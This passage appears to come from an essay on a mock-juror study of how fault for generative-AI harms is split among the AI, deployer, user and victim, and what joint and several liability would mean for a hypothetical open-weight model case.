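If the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share of the blame, as an employer answers for an employee, then some of that share "leaked" to the victim or the user in 71 of 97 judgments (73 percent). It went to the user alone in 31, to the victim alone in 23 and to both in 17. If raising all three parties' shares in proportion doesn't count as a leak, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27 percent). The 27 percent figure is better evidence that participants were shielding the deployer, because a proportional increase doesn't change how they see the three parties relative to each other. The 73 percent figure still matters to victims, who receive less money whatever the jurors intended.

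In Daniel's case, suppose 10 points moved from the developer to the missing fine-tuner. His recovery would fall from $400,000 to $300,000 under several liability and from $600,000 to $540,000 in California, but under joint liability he could still collect $900,000. If the 10 points moved to Daniel instead, his recovery would fall by $100,000 under all three rules.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore propose joint and several liability for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that can't be divided among them. They note that Nevada and Oregon normally use several liability but make exceptions for some kinds of pollution. They accept that their rule wouldn't help when blame shifts only to the victim, and that it could burden small AI companies.

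The last phase of the experiment provides some evidence against the worry that jurors might invent some fault for a rich company so that the victim gets paid. Among participants who had learned of a threshold that changed who could collect what, 10 of 258 judgments (3.9 percent) crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3 percent) among those who hadn't. Those who crossed it and explained themselves cited the facts and didn't mention the money. One assumed that the deployer had promised to keep the manuscript safe and raised its fault from 10 percent to 51, exactly the level at which it would owe the whole recoverable loss.

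The researchers didn't tell participants whether anyone could pay, since courts usually keep this from juries too. But a jury in Daniel's case would notice that the fine-tuner wasn't in the courtroom, and might guess that Daniel would lose half his compensation unless the developer paid more. The experiment can't show how jurors would react to that. The participants also worked alone from short written descriptions, heard no lawyers or witnesses, and didn't deliberate. Real verdict forms never have a box for the AI system's fault, and some participants may have blamed the AI mainly because the researchers offered it as a choice.

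For open-weight models, the study's most important limit is that it treats the developer and the deployer as one party. Nguyen and colleagues explain that both are likely to be corporations, which can divide the risk by contract. That is a fair assumption about OpenAI and a large business customer, but Alibaba doesn't negotiate with a hobbyist who downloads Qwen, and the hobbyist may be impossible to find. The experiment also had no fine-tuner, model hub or local software maker, so it provides little evidence of how jurors would divide fault among them.

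Another problem is that the proposal covers only those who deploy or use AI. Arguably, that excludes a developer that just publishes weights, a hub that stores the file, and a company whose software runs on somebody else's computer. If a court read the rule that way in a state with several liability, Daniel would still recover only $400,000.
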